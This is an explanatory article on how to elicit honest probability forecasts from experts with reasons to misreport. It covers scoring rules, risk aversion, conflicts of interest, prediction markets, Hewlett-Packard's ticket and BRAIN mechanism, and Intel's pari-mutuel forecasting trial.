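# Eliciting probabilities without a market from experts who have reasons to shade their answers

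## Why an expert may not report the probability she believes

Probability elicitation means asking a person to state, as a number, how likely she thinks an uncertain event is. Organisers use it when they have no long record of similar events from which to calculate a frequency, such as when a company is about to launch a new product or a government wants to know whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The organiser sees only the expert's report, which can differ from her belief. An expert shades her report when, for some benefit to herself, she gives a probability other than the one she believes.

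Shading is a separate problem from error, since an honest forecaster can still be badly wrong. Paying her may make her think harder, but it won't give her knowledge she lacks. The review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes an old formulation by the statisticians Matheson and Winkler that payments for forecasts should make people both careful and honest; honesty is the harder of the two to check.

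### Scoring rules

The standard tool is the proper scoring rule, which pays the expert an amount that depends on her report and on what then happens. An expert who has no other stake and is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average payment and not about how much it varies, maximises that average by reporting her true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns her strictly less on average.

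Paying an expert in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is the most obvious scheme, gives her a reason to misreport. If she believes that an event has a 10% chance and reports r, her expected payment is proportional to 0.1r + 0.9(1 − r). This falls as r rises, so she does best by reporting zero. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the same fault in the version for continuous quantities, which rewards putting too much probability on the most likely values.

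Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the literature. Write p_i for the probability that the expert gave to the outcome i that occurred:

Logarithmic score: ln p_i

Quadratic score: 2p_i − (the sum of p_j² over all possible outcomes j) − 1

The quadratic score is also called the Brier score. Some papers, such as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), omit the −1, which doesn't change the best report. In practice, the quadratic and logarithmic rules differ at extreme probabilities. An expert who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores −2 under the quadratic rule and minus infinity under the logarithmic rule.

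If an expert believes an event has probability q and reports r, her expected logarithmic score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). As r increases, the first term rises at a rate of q/r and the second falls at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − r). These rates are equal only when r = q, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Expected cost of the misreport |
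|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.362 | 0.037 |
| 10% | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 5% | −2.996 | −0.051 | −0.346 | 0.021 |
| 1% | −4.605 | −0.010 | −0.470 | 0.144 |

An honest answer earns the expert only slightly more on average. Halving her answer from 10% to 5% lowers her expected score by about 0.02 units. If the organiser pays $100 a unit, on top of a fixed fee that keeps the total positive, she loses an average of about $2 per question, while an honest expert's payment varies by about $220 depending on whether the event happens. She would have to answer a great many questions before that loss became noticeable in her earnings.

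Other proper rules share the logarithmic rule's flatness. Gneiting and Raftery prove that proper rules correspond to convex curves, which show the average payment for an honest report at each belief. The average payment for any fixed report, plotted against the expert's belief, is a straight line that touches the curve at that report. If she misreports, her line touches the curve somewhere else and passes below it at her actual belief, so she expects a lower payment. But a tangent stays close to a smooth curve near the point where they touch, so a small misreport lowers her average payment very little. Organisers have some choice of proper rule, and *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) treats that choice as an optimisation problem. If payments are capped, though, a rule that is steeper in one range of probabilities has to be flatter in another.

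Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested how people respond to incentives this weak. They used a variant of the quadratic score that pays in chances of winning $8. A participant who knows the right answer is 80% has an 84% chance of the prize if she reports it, 83% if she reports 70%, and 80% if she reports 60%. Students who were given the details of these incentives gave more false answers than students who were not, and the false answers leaned toward 50%. The questions were about coloured urns with stated odds, so nobody had a career or an investment to protect. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same economists reached the same conclusion about the most popular elicitation methods generally. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports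 a milder finding by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared such methods with simply asking and found that the methods' theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

Danz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which proper scoring rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment, so payment probably has some use. But the incentive a scoring rule gives the expert to be honest seems slight, and a modest incentive from elsewhere can outweigh it.

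### Risk tolerance, outcome stakes and reporting stakes

The proof that honest reporting is best assumed an expert who cares only about her average payment. Many people will accept a lower average for less variation, and under a scoring rule they can reduce variation by moving their reports toward the middle. Bland (2026), in *Estimating some risk preferences to make better decisions*, calculated this effect for an Australian football tipping competition with a logarithmic payoff. He made 80 choices between lotteries, fitted a standard utility function to them, and found himself somewhat averse to variation, though the estimate was imprecise (0.26 on his scale, with a standard deviation of 0.19). The estimate for his fellow tipster Tony Corke was −0.08, close to neutral. At Bland's estimate, the best report is about 73% for a belief of 80%, and about 17% for a belief of 10%.

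An expert with low risk tolerance reports probabilities closer to even than the ones she believes, while an expert with high tolerance reports more extreme ones. A cautious expert who is otherwise honest may therefore overstate the chance of a rare disaster only because of how the organiser pays her.

A stake in the outcome gives an expert a different reason to misreport. A health agency might ask an analyst who owns shares in a drug company how likely the regulator is to reject the company's new drug. If the regulator rejects it, she will be poorer whatever she reported, and an extra hundred dollars will matter more to her. She therefore overstates the chance of rejection, in effect buying a little insurance from whoever pays the scores. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a rejection, and the payments are small relative to her wealth, the logarithmic score leads her to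 report about 18% when she believes 10%.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show when a financial stake in the outcome can distort an expert's report. If her utility is linear in money, so that a dollar is worth the same to her however rich or poor she is, the stake has no effect and she reports her belief. With nonlinear utility, a stake can distort her report under every procedure they study. They call the absence of such a stake the no-stakes condition, and the organiser has no easy way to verify it. A report of 18% could come from an expert who believes 18% and has no stake, or from one who believes 10% and owns shares whose value depends on the outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) makes the more general point that ordinary data on people's choices cannot test the condition. Human extinction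 is the extreme case. Money is worth nothing to an expert who will not be alive to spend it, so her best report of the probability of extinction is zero whatever she believes.

An expert with a reporting stake gains or loses from the report itself or from the decision it informs. Boutilier (2011) gives an example in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. A small-town mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain passes some threshold, and the local forecaster is related to the hall's owner. She benefits from the booking whether or not it rains. Suppose the threshold is 30% and she believes the chance of rain is 27%. Reporting 31% moves the ceremony and lowers her expected logarithmic score by 0.0038 units, or 38 cents at $100 a unit. A kickback of a few dollars would cover that loss.

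Experts asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe may have reasons to shade their answers in either direction. An employee who holds equity in an AI laboratory may go low because she expects a high figure to encourage regulation that would cut the value of her shares, or to annoy her managers. A safety researcher who depends on grants may go high because a high figure could strengthen her field's case for money. But the employee could also go high if she wants the world to think her company's technology is immensely powerful, and the researcher could go low if she worries about sounding like a crank to officials. Knowing where someone works is therefore not enough to tell which way she shades her answer, or by how much. Averaging answers from both groups is a poor remedy, because the result depends on how many of each the organiser happened to recruit.

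Experts who want to protect their reputation among colleagues may forecast close to the consensus they expect, as *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) points out. A group that does this will look more certain than its members are.

Changing the size of the payment cannot remove all of these distortions, because some shrink with smaller payments and others with larger ones. Kadane and colleagues show that for an expert with no outside stake, the distortion from risk tolerance vanishes as the payments shrink toward zero. An expert with a stake in what she reports needs larger payments. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that consults climate scientists about flood barriers, where one scientist has ties to a construction firm and another owns land that the barriers would devalue. They prove that no finite budget can rule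 out manipulation when the decision responds to what the experts believe, and that the worst-case damage grows with the ratio of the experts' outside interests to the budget. An organiser who pays more to offset an expert's career interests therefore also increases the distortion from her risk aversion.

### Markets, and formats without trading

In a prediction market, people trade "yes" shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 30 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 20% sells, or buys the matching "no" share. Observers read the resulting price as the group's probability. Nobody has to decide whose opinion counts, since people who are more confident can stake more. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites research in which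 such prices predicted outcomes at least as well as expert polls.

Most of that record comes from markets with many traders, but an organiser may have only ten or twenty experts. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) studied markets with groups of eight to thirteen students at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. Trade was so thin that some contracts did not change hands in a given round. The prices were only marginally better forecasts than assuming that every outcome was equally likely. The markets also fell into what Chen and colleagues call information traps, where the price of a wrong outcome climbs and stays up. This can happen when a few early trades move the price, and later traders who know little take the move as evidence and follow it. Another laboratory comparison, *Prediction Markets*, looked at designs for few traders and found that repeated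 polling of the group beat a conventional market when the information was complex.

The other worry is manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users at the time traded mainly for reputation and for winnings they could give to charity. Each bet moved the price up or down by five percentage points, and a control group of markets received none. Other traders pushed prices part of the way back, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up with a currency that users could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar results. The price changes were small enough to look plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that much larger ones would have persuaded fewer people. In an older experiment, the economist Colin Camerer bet on racehorses and cancelled the bets before the race, and the effect disappeared within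 about 20 minutes. But the Manifold markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, and for a small group of experts that finding matters more than Camerer's. In a market of fifteen colleagues, one person with a stake in the reported probability can move the price with little money, and few others are there to move it back.

In a non-trading format, each person states a probability or divides a fixed budget of tickets among the possible outcomes, and a rule fixed in advance combines the answers. Nobody needs to find a trading partner. If people answer separately, no early price can mislead those who answer later, and the organiser has a record of what each person said and can correct each person's answer individually. The drawback is that the organiser has to choose how to combine the answers, which traders do themselves in a market.

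The way the reports are combined can matter as much as the shading. Suppose two experts each believe and report 10%. Their average is 10%, but if they have independent evidence and the event had a 50% chance before either saw any, the correct method is to multiply their odds, which gives about 1%. If both are as cautious as Bland, each believes 10% but reports 17%. The average then rises to 17%, while multiplying the odds gives about 4%, more than three times the figure from honest reports.

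## The Hewlett-Packard ticket mechanism and its correction for risk tolerance

The Hewlett-Packard researchers whose small markets forecast poorly also designed a format that corrects for people's caution. In 2001 Chen and colleagues used those markets to learn how each participant behaves when money is at risk. Then they stopped the trading, asked each participant to spread 100 tickets over the possible outcomes, and adjusted each answer for that person's earlier behaviour before combining them all.

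### The market stage and the ticket stage

The participants were Stanford students, and the events were draws from an urn. At the start of each period, the experimenters picked a secret letter at random from A to J. They filled an urn with twelve balls, three for the secret letter and one for each of the other nine. Each student then privately saw a few draws, with the ball going back each time. Every time a student sees a letter, that letter becomes three times as likely to be the secret one, relative to the letters she hasn't seen. If she sees B, B and F, she should give B a 45% chance, F 15%, and each of the other eight letters 5%.

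In the first stage the students traded ten securities, one for each letter. If a security's letter was the secret one, it paid 1,000 francs, a laboratory currency that the students later exchanged for dollars. Otherwise it paid nothing. Each trading period had six 90-second rounds in which students entered bids and offers. At the end of each round the experimenters set the prices and completed the trades, and after the sixth they revealed the letter and paid out. A session had three to ten trading periods.

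The second stage used new letters and new draws, but each student saw the same kind of evidence as before. She received 100 tickets in each period and had to spend all of them, with at least one on every letter. A printed chart gave her payment for each number of tickets she might have placed on the true letter: 33 francs for one ticket, 516 for ten, 854 for fifty and 978 for ninety. The whole chart fits a simple formula, where n is the number of tickets on the true letter:

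Payment = 33 + 210 ln n

This is the logarithmic score with a fixed fee added, so a risk-neutral student does best by placing her tickets in proportion to her beliefs. The student who saw B, B and F should place 45 tickets on B, 15 on F and 5 on each of the others. She then earns 832 francs if the letter is B and 371 if it is one she never saw, for an average of 613. If she dislikes that much variation, she can put ten tickets on every letter and collect 516 francs whatever happens, but then her answer reveals nothing about what she saw. More plausibly, she compromises, with 24 tickets on B, 14 on F and seven or eight on each of the others. Her payment then ranges only from about 460 to 700 francs, and her average falls by about 25.

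### The risk exponent

Chen and colleagues combine the answers with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Write p_is for the share of tickets that person i places on outcome s, and β_i for her risk exponent:

P(s) = (p_1s^β_1 × p_2s^β_2 × … × p_Ns^β_N) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all outcomes)

If every exponent is 1, this is plain multiplication, which for an event with two outcomes means multiplying the odds. An exponent above 1 sharpens a person's answer and one below 1 flattens it. If the cautious student has an exponent of 2, squaring her 24, 14 and 8 tickets and rescaling recovers almost exactly the 45%, 15% and 5% she believes.

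Raising reports to a power corrects them exactly under one standard model of caution, in which a person's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is. Her utility from a payment x is −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. If the payment is c₁ + c₂ ln q for a report q, she maximises her expected utility by reporting probabilities proportional to her true ones raised to the power 1/(1 + ac₂). An exponent of 1 + ac₂ therefore recovers her beliefs. For the football tipster who would report 17% for a belief of 10%, and 73% for a belief of 80%, the right exponent is about 1.4 in both cases.

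In the formula, the exponent depends on the size of the payments (c₂) as well as on the person. If an organiser doubles the stakes, the tipster's exponent should rise from 1.4 to 1.8. An organiser who measures people's exponents in a game with small prizes and then asks them questions with larger prizes will correct their answers too little.

Chen and colleagues did not estimate a utility function. They calculated each exponent from the student's trading:

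β_i = r × (V_i ÷ σ_i) × c

V_i is the value of her securities at market prices, and σ_i measures how much that value varies with the outcome, using the market prices as probabilities. The term r reflects the group's attitude to risk. Exactly one of the ten securities will pay 1,000 francs, so in an efficient market the ten prices total 1,000. If they total only 800, Chen and colleagues infer that the traders as a group are averse to risk and set r at 1,000/800, or 1.25. The constant c scales the exponents so that they average 1 when r is 1.

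As a measure of caution, the ratio V_i/σ_i is rightly high for a student who spreads her money over many letters, but it is also high for a student whose securities are worth a lot because she traded well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio captures both risk attitude and predictive power. This matters because raising a report to the power of 2 has the same effect as counting the person twice. For a cautious student, that recovers evidence she held back. A risk-neutral student who trades well has held nothing back, so counting her evidence twice makes the group's forecast too confident. Her high exponent also lowers everyone else's, since the average exponent is fixed.

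Faults in the market also affect the exponent, because V_i, σ_i and r depend on prices, and trading was thin. The prices may add up to less than 1,000 because traders are cautious or because some prices are stale. A participant who wants more influence over the final forecast can also raise her own exponent by holding a balanced, low-risk set of securities in the first stage. An exponent can only make a report more or less extreme, so it cannot undo the shading of an expert who pushes a particular answer up or down for the sake of her career.

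### Results from five sessions

Because the draws came from an urn, the experimenters could calculate the right answer given everything that everyone in the room had seen, which is an answer no company ever has. They pooled all the draws, applied Bayes' rule, and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each forecast was from the result. This divergence is the average logarithmic score that someone would lose by reporting the forecast instead of the full-information answer, so it is zero when the two match. A distance of 0.4 means that the forecast typically gave the true letter about 67% of the probability that full information would have given it, and a distance of 1.2 means about 30%.

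| Session | Students | Equal odds for all letters | Market prices | Best single student | Plain multiplication | Multiplication with risk exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.977 | 1.222 | 0.844 | 1.105 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.501 | 1.112 | 1.128 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.689 | 1.053 | 0.876 | 0.489 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.635 | 1.136 | 1.074 | 0.253 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.640 | 1.371 | 1.164 | 0.478 | 0.395 |

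With risk exponents, the combined ticket forecast was on average about a third as far from the full-information answer as the market prices were, and it was more accurate than the best single student in every session. The students had more practice with tickets, since every session had more ticket periods than trading periods, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The evidence for the exponents themselves is much weaker. Plain multiplication did as well without them in session 2, and in session 4 they made the forecast worse, raising the distance from 0.253 to 0.413. They helped modestly in sessions 3 and 5. Most of their apparent advantage comes from session 1, which had only seven ticket periods, and the results of plain multiplication varied widely between those periods. Over the other four sessions, the average distance is 0.357 without the exponents and 0.359 with them.

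So most of the improvement came from asking people separately and multiplying their answers, neither of which requires a measure of risk tolerance. The students may not have been very cautious with the sums used in the laboratory, or the exponents may have measured their caution badly, and we can't tell which from the results. Either way, an organiser could have skipped the trading stage, the most cumbersome part of the procedure, and lost little in four of the five sessions.

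### Shared information counted more than once

Each student in the five sessions had her own draws, so the students' evidence was independent, as multiplication requires. But experts in the same field mostly read the same papers. Suppose three of them read the same report about an event that started at even odds, and each concludes that it has a 10% chance. Together they know no more than any one of them, so the right answer is still 10%. Multiplying their odds of 1 to 9 gives 1 to 729, or a probability of 0.14%, and with ten such experts it would give about one in 3.5 billion.

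In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) measured how much shared information hurt the forecasts in five new sessions, where students saw some of the same balls as others. In the first three, the original formula's forecasts were 50% to 105% further from the right answer than a forecast that gave every letter the same chance. In one period, the forecast had a tall false peak at the letter on the shared ball.

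Their remedy adds another set of tickets. Each student again traded in a market and saw her draws, and her screen marked which were private and which were shared. She then allocated 100 tickets twice. The "Make Your Best Bet" allocation worked as before. In "What Do We All Know", she tried to guess how someone else in the room would place tickets.

The software then paired her with the student whose guesses were most similar to hers. It calculated their match by squaring the share of tickets they had placed alike, so two students who agreed on 70 tickets had a match of 49%. For this part, she earned the match multiplied by an amount from another logarithmic chart, which depended on how many tickets her partner had put on the true letter. In the paper's sample screen, a student earns 662 francs in the ordinary game for putting 20 tickets on the true letter. His partner's tickets are worth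 178 francs, so his 49% match earns him another 87 francs, for a total of 749.

A student cannot change her partner's tickets, so she can raise her payment only by matching them more closely. Her private draws don't help her do this, since nobody else has seen them. The shared draws are the only evidence she knows her partner has, so the sensible guess is the probabilities that follow from those draws alone. The student on the sample screen mostly did this. He put 25 tickets on each of the two shared letters, though he also put ten on each of his two private letters, where the shared draws alone would justify about seven.

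Any other allocation that two students both expect is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by departing from it alone. For example, both could put ten tickets on every letter. Chen and colleagues tried to discourage this by paying more, on average, when a pair agrees on something informative. On their chart, two students who both report what two different shared balls imply earn about 480 francs each on average, compared with a certain 388 if both spread their tickets evenly. But the 480 is an average of about 920 and 150, so two cautious students might well prefer the 388, which means that risk tolerance distorts the correction as well as the reports it is meant to correct.

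Once the tickets are in, the general version of the correction divides each person's best bet by her estimate of what everyone knows (q_is), and multiplies the results:

P(s) is proportional to (p_1s ÷ q_1s)^β_1 × … × (p_Ns ÷ q_Ns)^β_N

For the three experts who read the same report, both numbers are 10%, so every ratio is 1 and the combined answer goes back to 50%. The formula removes the shared evidence when it should count it once. Chen and colleagues also give a version that merges the estimates of shared knowledge into one and multiplies it back in, which gives the correct 10%. This version requires everyone to have seen the same shared evidence.

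Both versions also wrongly apply the risk exponent to the whole ratio, when only the best bet needs it. Suppose that all the evidence held by the tipster with an exponent of 1.4 is shared and points to 10%. He reports 17% as his best bet and, if he has no reason to shade his guess about what others know, 10% for shared knowledge. The general version turns this into 70%, so evidence against the event counts for it. The special version gives 21%. Applying the exponent to the best bet alone would fix this.

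The experiment compared the general correction with the original formula and with an ideal correction, for which the experimenters used the shared draws that they themselves had handed out:

| Session | Private and shared draws | Equal odds | Market prices | Best single student | Original formula | General correction | Ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 private, 2 shared | 1.332 | 0.847 | 0.932 | 2.095 | 0.825 | 0.279 |
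| 7 | 2 private, 2 shared | 1.420 | 0.979 | 0.919 | 2.911 | 0.798 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 3 private, 1 shared | 1.668 | 1.349 | 1.033 | 2.531 | 0.718 | 0.366 |
| 9 | 3 private, 1 shared by half the group | 1.596 | 0.851 | 1.072 | 0.951 | 0.798 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 3 private, 1 shared, with two different shared balls in use | 1.528 | 0.798 | 1.174 | 0.886 | 1.015 | 0.472 |

The general correction fixed the forecast in the three sessions where everyone had seen the same shared balls. It beat the best student in all five sessions and the market in four, although it beat the market only narrowly in sessions 6 and 9. In session 10, which had two different shared balls, it did worse than both the market and the uncorrected forecast. That session is probably the most like a real group of experts, in which different sets of colleagues have read different things.

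Chen and colleagues take the good results of the ideal correction as evidence that they understand how people mix private and shared evidence. That may be so, but unlike the general correction, the ideal one uses the true shared draws and also multiplies the shared evidence back in. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from the formula rather than from how well the students guessed. The paper also reports good figures for the special version, with distances from 0.327 to 0.793, but these rely on only two students' estimates of shared knowledge. The experimenters found the best pair by testing every pair against the right answer, which an organiser who doesn't already have the answer can't do.

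The market prices were mediocre in all ten sessions, but they never failed as badly as the original formula did. Traders who see the same ball don't each move the price as if only they had seen it, or at least not to the same degree. A formula that multiplies answers requires information about who shares which observations, and the students could provide it because their screens showed it. But an expert who has spent ten years in a field would find it hard to separate what she worked out herself from what everyone around her believes.

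### Memory chips and BRAIN

Hewlett-Packard also tried the tickets on its own forecasts, in a trial that Schonfeld described in *Why gambling at the office pays* (*Business 2.0*, September 2006). About ten managers held a monthly conference call to argue about the future price of memory chips, and then voted on an official forecast. Leslie Fine, one of the three researchers, said that the loudest person usually got heard. Some 70 of the company's buyers relied on the forecast to price computers and other hardware, often months before buying the chips. For the trial, the managers and ten other colleagues logged on to an internal website after each meeting and spread 100 tickets over ranges of prices. The winning player each quarter received up to $250.

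The tickets beat the official forecast six times in eight and tied with it twice. This is encouraging, but differences other than the risk exponents could explain the improvement. The ticket group included everyone who had made the official forecast plus ten more people, and they answered privately, for money, and after hearing the argument. The trial was only a few months old and the forecasts looked as far as six months ahead, so the eight results probably overlapped and should not count as eight separate tests. The prize may also be a problem. If only the winner is paid, a player gains by making a bold allocation that will occasionally come first, whereas the logarithmic chart rewards an honest one.

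According to Schonfeld, a conventional trading market that Hewlett-Packard had tried earlier also beat the official forecast six times in eight, in that case for monthly computer sales. On that evidence, the tickets were no more accurate than trading, but they were easier to use. Managers had found the market confusing, training took time, trades were infrequent, and Fine said most employees were surprisingly bad at trading.

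Fine and Bernardo Huberman built the method into software called BRAIN, short for Behaviorally Robust Aggregation of Information in Networks. Its first business test was in the finance department of HP Services, a division with revenue of about $12 billion a year. Fourteen finance managers bet on monthly revenue and operating profit. Schonfeld reports that their bets were 40% more accurate than the official profit forecasts, or $10 million to $50 million closer to the actual figures. The manager who vouched for these results had sponsored the trial and taken part in it.

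*System and method for finance forecasting* (Fine, Huberman and Blocher, 2004), a patent application from the same period, describes how BRAIN measured risk tolerance. A newcomer must first trade in a market with several rounds, from which the software calculates her exponent. After that she only places tokens. The organiser divides the possible revenue figures into ranges, narrower near the initial estimate (about $7 million wide in the example) and wider at the edges. Around the twelfth of the month, participants worldwide have two or three days to place their tokens in a single round. The company pays them after the actual figure arrives, around the eighth of the next month. Administrators see only employee numbers, which the software may also encrypt, so that people can bet against the official projection without their managers finding out.

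BRAIN therefore kept the trading but hid it from view. In *Idea Futures markets obsolete?*, Peter (2004), a blogger who heard Huberman speak that autumn, called the method a hybrid of a survey and a market, and noted that it needed at least nine or so people. He thought it should be harder to manipulate than an open market, since the organiser decides who takes part and how much each person counts. But he also thought the organiser would probably miss some of the best-informed people, whom an open market would attract by offering them a profit.

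By 2008 Hewlett-Packard was offering BRAIN to clients, including the telecommunications company Swisscom, which ran a pilot to predict demand for services such as internet television. Lohr (2008), in *Betting to Improve the Odds*, quotes Huberman as wanting to reduce the wisdom of crowds to "the wisdom of 12 or 13 people". Huberman also told Lohr that the memory-chip forecasts had been up to 70% more accurate than the company's traditional models, but gave no average. It is uncertain when the chip forecasts began, because Lohr puts their start about a year before his article, which is later than Schonfeld's account of them.

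In *Moving beyond prediction markets*, part of an online exchange, Servan-Schreiber (2009), who ran the competing forecasting company NewsFutures, argued that betting itself makes such forecasts accurate and that trading is only one way to bet. He cited a comparison over 210 American football games in which the simple average of 1,966 people's predictions, scored with the quadratic rule, did as well as two prediction markets. Robin Hanson, an economist and early proponent of prediction markets, agreed that simple averages often work well but said they can do badly when a few participants hold most of the information. His larger worry was that companies were selling secret methods of scoring and combining opinions, without published proofs or experiments. He thought people should be able to see how their answers affect both the group's forecast and their own payment, and that nobody should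 assume people will answer a complicated mechanism truthfully just because they are told to.

Hewlett-Packard had published BRAIN's basic formulas, so the secrecy complaint applies to it only partly. But a finance manager placing tokens could hardly have worked out how an exponent calculated from her trades months earlier would change her answer.

BRAIN never became the business its inventors hoped for. The venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia considered funding a start-up around it, but the deal fell through. By September 2009, Fine was chief scientist of Crowdcast, a small forecasting company (Bowman, 2009, *Your Company's Future*). That month Hewlett-Packard received a patent on the original method, *System and method for forecasting uncertain events with adjustments for participants characteristics* (2009).

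Crowdcast gave participants virtual money to bet on ranges of results, and people with good records gained more influence over the forecasts. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) quotes Fine calling this "a meritocracy of information". Bowman's description of the product includes no test of risk tolerance. A system without one does not distinguish good judgement from a taste for risk, since a reckless bettor who gets lucky also gains influence.

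### Why the method carries over badly to rare events

Schonfeld mentions an oil company that wanted to use BRAIN to predict leaks at a refinery. The true chance of a serious leak in a given week may be well below 1%, which the ticket format cannot express. An expert who believes the chance is 0.1% has to place at least one ticket in 100 on a leak and so report 1%, ten times too much. This hardly mattered in the urn experiments, where a student who saw three identical balls would still give each of the other letters a chance of almost 3%, and would have to see five identical balls to go below 1%.

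The floor is necessary because the logarithmic payment for zero tickets is minus infinity. An organiser could hand out 10,000 tickets and lower the floor to 0.01%, but on the Hewlett-Packard scale an expert with a single ticket on the true outcome would then owe the organiser 934 francs. To avoid this, the organiser would have to add a large fixed fee or shrink the payments, and smaller payments give an expert less reason to think about the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

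Multiplication does more damage than the floor. In the laboratory everyone knew that the ten letters started with equal chances, and the formula depends on it. For an event with two outcomes, the general rule is to start from the odds before anyone saw any evidence, and then multiply by the factor by which each expert's evidence has changed them. The Hewlett-Packard formula leaves this step out, which is harmless only when the starting odds are even. Say two experts with independent evidence each report a 2% chance of a leak. The correct combined answer depends almost entirely on where they started:

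| Chance before any evidence | Correct combined chance when two experts each report 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 29% |

If leaks normally occur in 1% of weeks, each expert has seen something that doubles the chance to 2%, and together they should be more worried than either would be alone. The Hewlett-Packard formula gives 0.04%, which is about a hundred times too low. A refinery has records that the organiser can use to estimate the usual rate. For an event that has never happened, the experts may disagree about the starting chance as much as about the evidence, and the organiser has no neutral figure to use in the formula.

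An error in the risk exponent also distorts small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. Applying an exponent of 1.4 to someone who needs no correction changes a report of 40% to 36%, but a report of 2% to 0.4%. To get the exponent right, the organiser needs to watch the same people bet on similar questions that resolve quickly. Chen and colleagues could do this because they revealed the secret letter at the end of every trading period, and the finance managers waited only about a month for an outcome.

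## Pooled-prize ticket allocation at Intel and in film forecasting

Intel also asked employees to forecast with tickets, but without first running a trading game or correcting for each person's caution. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017) describe a long-running field test inside the company in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*. The design borrows from pari-mutuel betting, in which an American racetrack pools all the money bet on a race, takes a cut, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner.

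### How the prize pool works

The organiser divides the range of possible sales into intervals and gives each participant a budget of tickets to place on them. Once the actual figure is known, participants share a prize in proportion to the number of tickets each placed on the correct interval. Until then, the organiser treats the pooled tickets as a probability distribution. If 40% of all the tickets are on an interval, the group's probability for it is 40%.

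Suppose three employees forecast next quarter's sales of a chip, with 100 tickets each and a prize pool of $300:

| Sales | Manager | Planner | Analyst | All tickets | Group's probability | Prize per winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 900,000 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 10% | $10.00 |
| 900,000 to 1 million | 25 | 50 | 45 | 120 | 40% | $2.50 |
| 1 million to 1.1 million | 50 | 25 | 45 | 120 | 40% | $2.50 |
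| Over 1.1 million | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10% | $10.00 |

If sales come to 1,050,000, the manager gets $125, the analyst $112.50 and the planner $62.50. If they exceed 1.1 million, the manager gets $200 for her 20 tickets on the top interval. But if the planner had moved his 20 tickets from the bottom interval to the top one, the pool would be split among 50 winning tickets and the manager would get only $120. On Hewlett-Packard's chart, a person's payment did not depend on other people's tickets.

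A participant therefore does better if she knows where the others have put their tickets. If the analyst's tickets match her beliefs, she gives each extreme interval a 5% chance. The other two have put 12.5% of their tickets on each extreme, which she thinks is far too many. Her best reply is to put 50 tickets on each middle interval and none on the extremes, which raises her expected winnings from $106.25 to $108. The organiser then sees no tickets from her on outcomes she gives a combined 10% chance, so the rule is not proper.

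Her exaggeration moves the group's forecast toward what she believes, lowering the probability of each extreme from 10% to 8.3%. In a larger group, where her tickets hardly affect the totals, she would put all 100 on whichever interval looked most underrated. The totals could still be accurate, because people keep moving tickets until no interval looks underrated. But the organiser can no longer treat one person's allocation as a record of her beliefs, so applying a risk exponent to it would not recover them.

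The safe choice in a prize pool is to copy everyone else, whereas in the Hewlett-Packard experiment it was to spread tickets evenly. If the analyst divides her tickets in the same proportions as the other two have, she gets exactly $100 whatever the outcome, and her tickets don't change the group's forecast.

Participants whose tickets are a small part of the pool would be honest at only one degree of caution, when their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their winnings. The other people's tickets then subtract from a participant's satisfaction an amount that she can't change, so her best allocation matches her beliefs. But few employees with salaries and savings are that cautious about a prize of a few hundred dollars.

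When everyone has the same budget, the pooled forecast is a plain average of the allocations. Unlike the original Hewlett-Packard formula, an average doesn't count shared evidence more than once or need a starting probability. But when people hold separate evidence that points the same way, the average is less extreme than their combined evidence warrants. The format relies on participants noticing each other's bets and learning from them. Gillen and colleagues argue that the incentives at Intel encouraged people to reveal what they knew promptly and to converge on shared beliefs.

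### The Intel field test

*A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), the working paper on the Intel project, reports that the ticket forecasts were very accurate at short horizons and beat the company's official forecast 59% of the time. The 2017 journal article also reports that they were very accurate at short horizons, and adds that they did especially well for direct sales channels. Its abstract omits the 59% figure and describes the ticket forecasts as "often" more accurate than Intel's own.

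The 59% success rate justifies saying "often" but little more. Two equally good forecasts would each win half the time, and it would take about 120 independent comparisons to distinguish a 59% success rate clearly from luck. Sales forecasts from one company are not independent, because a single surprise such as a recession affects several products and quarters at once. A success rate also does not measure the size of the errors. A forecast that is slightly better in 59 cases out of 100 and badly wrong in the other 41 would be a poor replacement for the official one.

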